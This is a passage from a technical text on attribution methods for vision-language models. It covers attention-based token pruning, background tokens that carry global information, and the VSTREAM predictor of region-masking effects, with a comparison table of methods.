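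How well attention ranks tokens also depends on the layer. To save computation, a pruning method has to delete tokens in early layers, where attention is a poor guide to which tokens matter. FastV's failures are therefore evidence against using attention in the second layer, but attention in the middle layers of the same model may rank the tokens well.

The task also gets harder as fewer tokens remain. In Takezoe and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL, FastV preserved 98.9% of the original performance after removing two thirds of the image tokens, but only 71.4% after removing 89%. Random deletion can be hard to beat when objects are large. If a bus covers 20 patches and one is enough to recognise its colour, keeping a random 10% of tokens preserves at least one bus patch about 88% of the time. For a road sign that covers two patches, the figure is 19%. Even a good ranking of tokens would therefore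 perform little better than random deletion on a benchmark full of large objects, but clearly better on one with small text.

Pruning is also only a rough measure of causal contribution. When a model deletes tokens after its second layer, those tokens have already passed some information to other tokens, and the softmax redistributes their weight among the tokens that remain. If the model still performs well, this shows that it did not need the deleted tokens as a group, but not that the most attended of the remaining tokens contributed the most.

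### Where an important token lies

Readers often judge an attention map by whether the bright patches lie on the object in question, which can be misleading because the encoder mixes information between patches before the image tokens reach the language model. Takezoe and colleagues cite work by Darcet and colleagues on tokens in plain background areas that collect information about the whole picture and lose the detail of their own patch. A token from the sky above a bus could therefore carry information about the street scene, and deleting it could change the model's answer even though the sky is irrelevant.

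A heatmap that highlights background may therefore be faithful. Location still matters on average, though, since pruning improved when Takezoe and colleagues restricted the encoder's choices to objects. Finding out which part of a photograph mattered requires changing the pixels and running the encoder again. Masking a token in the language model instead measures the effect of whatever that token contains, wherever the information came from. If painting over the sky leaves the answer unchanged but masking the sky's tokens changes it, those tokens were carrying information from elsewhere in the picture.

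### Predicting ablation effects from attention

Attention may contain information about causal effects that a simple average loses. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to extract this information. Their system, VSTREAM, works with models that write out their reasoning before answering. It estimates which image regions each reasoning step depends on while the model is still writing.

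VSTREAM first groups the image tokens into regions, typically 16 to 128 of them, using features from a separate vision model. For a reasoning step $S$ and a region $R_k$, it calculates the average attention in every layer $l$ and head $h$:

$$a_{S,k}^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|R_k|} \sum_{t \in S} \sum_{i \in R_k} \alpha_{ti}^{(l,h)} .$$

A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 such numbers per region. The region's predicted effect is the weighted sum of these numbers, with one learned coefficient per head. Averaging over the region's tokens also corrects for its size.

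To learn the coefficients, Kang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and masked 32 random sets of regions in each. They measured how much each mask lowered the log-probability of the original text, then chose the coefficients that gave the highest correlation between predicted and measured effects. As printed, the training formula would give helpful regions negative scores, so the code presumably reverses a sign. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

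The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on five kinds of task. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is a correlation between the predicted and measured effects of masking random sets of regions. The top-five drop is how much the output's score falls when the five highest-ranked regions are masked.

| Method | LDS | Top-five drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
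| Attention averaged over layers and heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient with respect to the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP (relevance traced back through the layers) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM (maps from intermediate activations) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because they are all positive, so the predicted effect always grows as more regions are masked, which is usually correct. If so, the 0.40 for average attention is only 0.09 better than counting the masked regions. VSTREAM uses the same attention weights and reaches 0.72, so averaging the heads equally must have discarded most of the useful information. Results were similar for the other models, including GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, on which average attention scored 0.41 and VSTREAM 0.70.

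The learned coefficients can compensate for some of the differences between weights and contributions. If one head's value vectors are usually short, or a later layer usually does not use its output, training can give that head a coefficient near zero. But the coefficient is the same for every picture, so it cannot adjust for a patch whose value vector is unusually long or whose content points away from the answer in a particular picture.

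VSTREAM also adds up the effects of separate regions, so it cannot represent redundancy between them, such as that between a red bus and its reflection in a shop window. MultiSHAP's interaction index can represent redundancy between an image patch and a word, but it requires much more computation.

The scores have no fixed scale either. The training objective is a correlation, which stays the same if all the coefficients double, so a region with twice the score need not have twice the effect. The objective calibrates only the pattern of effects within an example, although Kang and colleagues describe the total importance of a region as calibrated. For finer maps, VSTREAM divides each region's score among its patches according to the attention of the separate vision model. The detail within a region therefore reflects that model's attention and does not estimate what the reasoning model used.

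VSTREAM was less accurate than TAM on coding problems, where masking TAM's top five regions lowered the score by 1.06 and masking VSTREAM's lowered it by 0.91. VSTREAM's main advantage is speed, as it runs about 80 to 120 times as fast as the three methods of similar accuracy.

VSTREAM predicts the effect of masking image regions while the text written so far stays the same. If the model has already written "the bus is red" in its reasoning, masking the bus may have little effect on the final answer, because the colour is now in the text. VSTREAM would then report a low visual contribution for the answer, and a reader would have to go back to the earlier step to find the bus's contribution. VTRACE's corrected attribution includes such indirect paths from the image through the text to the answer.

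The training data also came only from examples that the model answered correctly. Attention may relate to causal effects differently when the model makes mistakes, which are the cases that most interest someone checking its reasoning. They can test the prediction for a single doubtful step by masking the highest-ranked region and recalculating the probability of the same text, which takes one more pass through the model.
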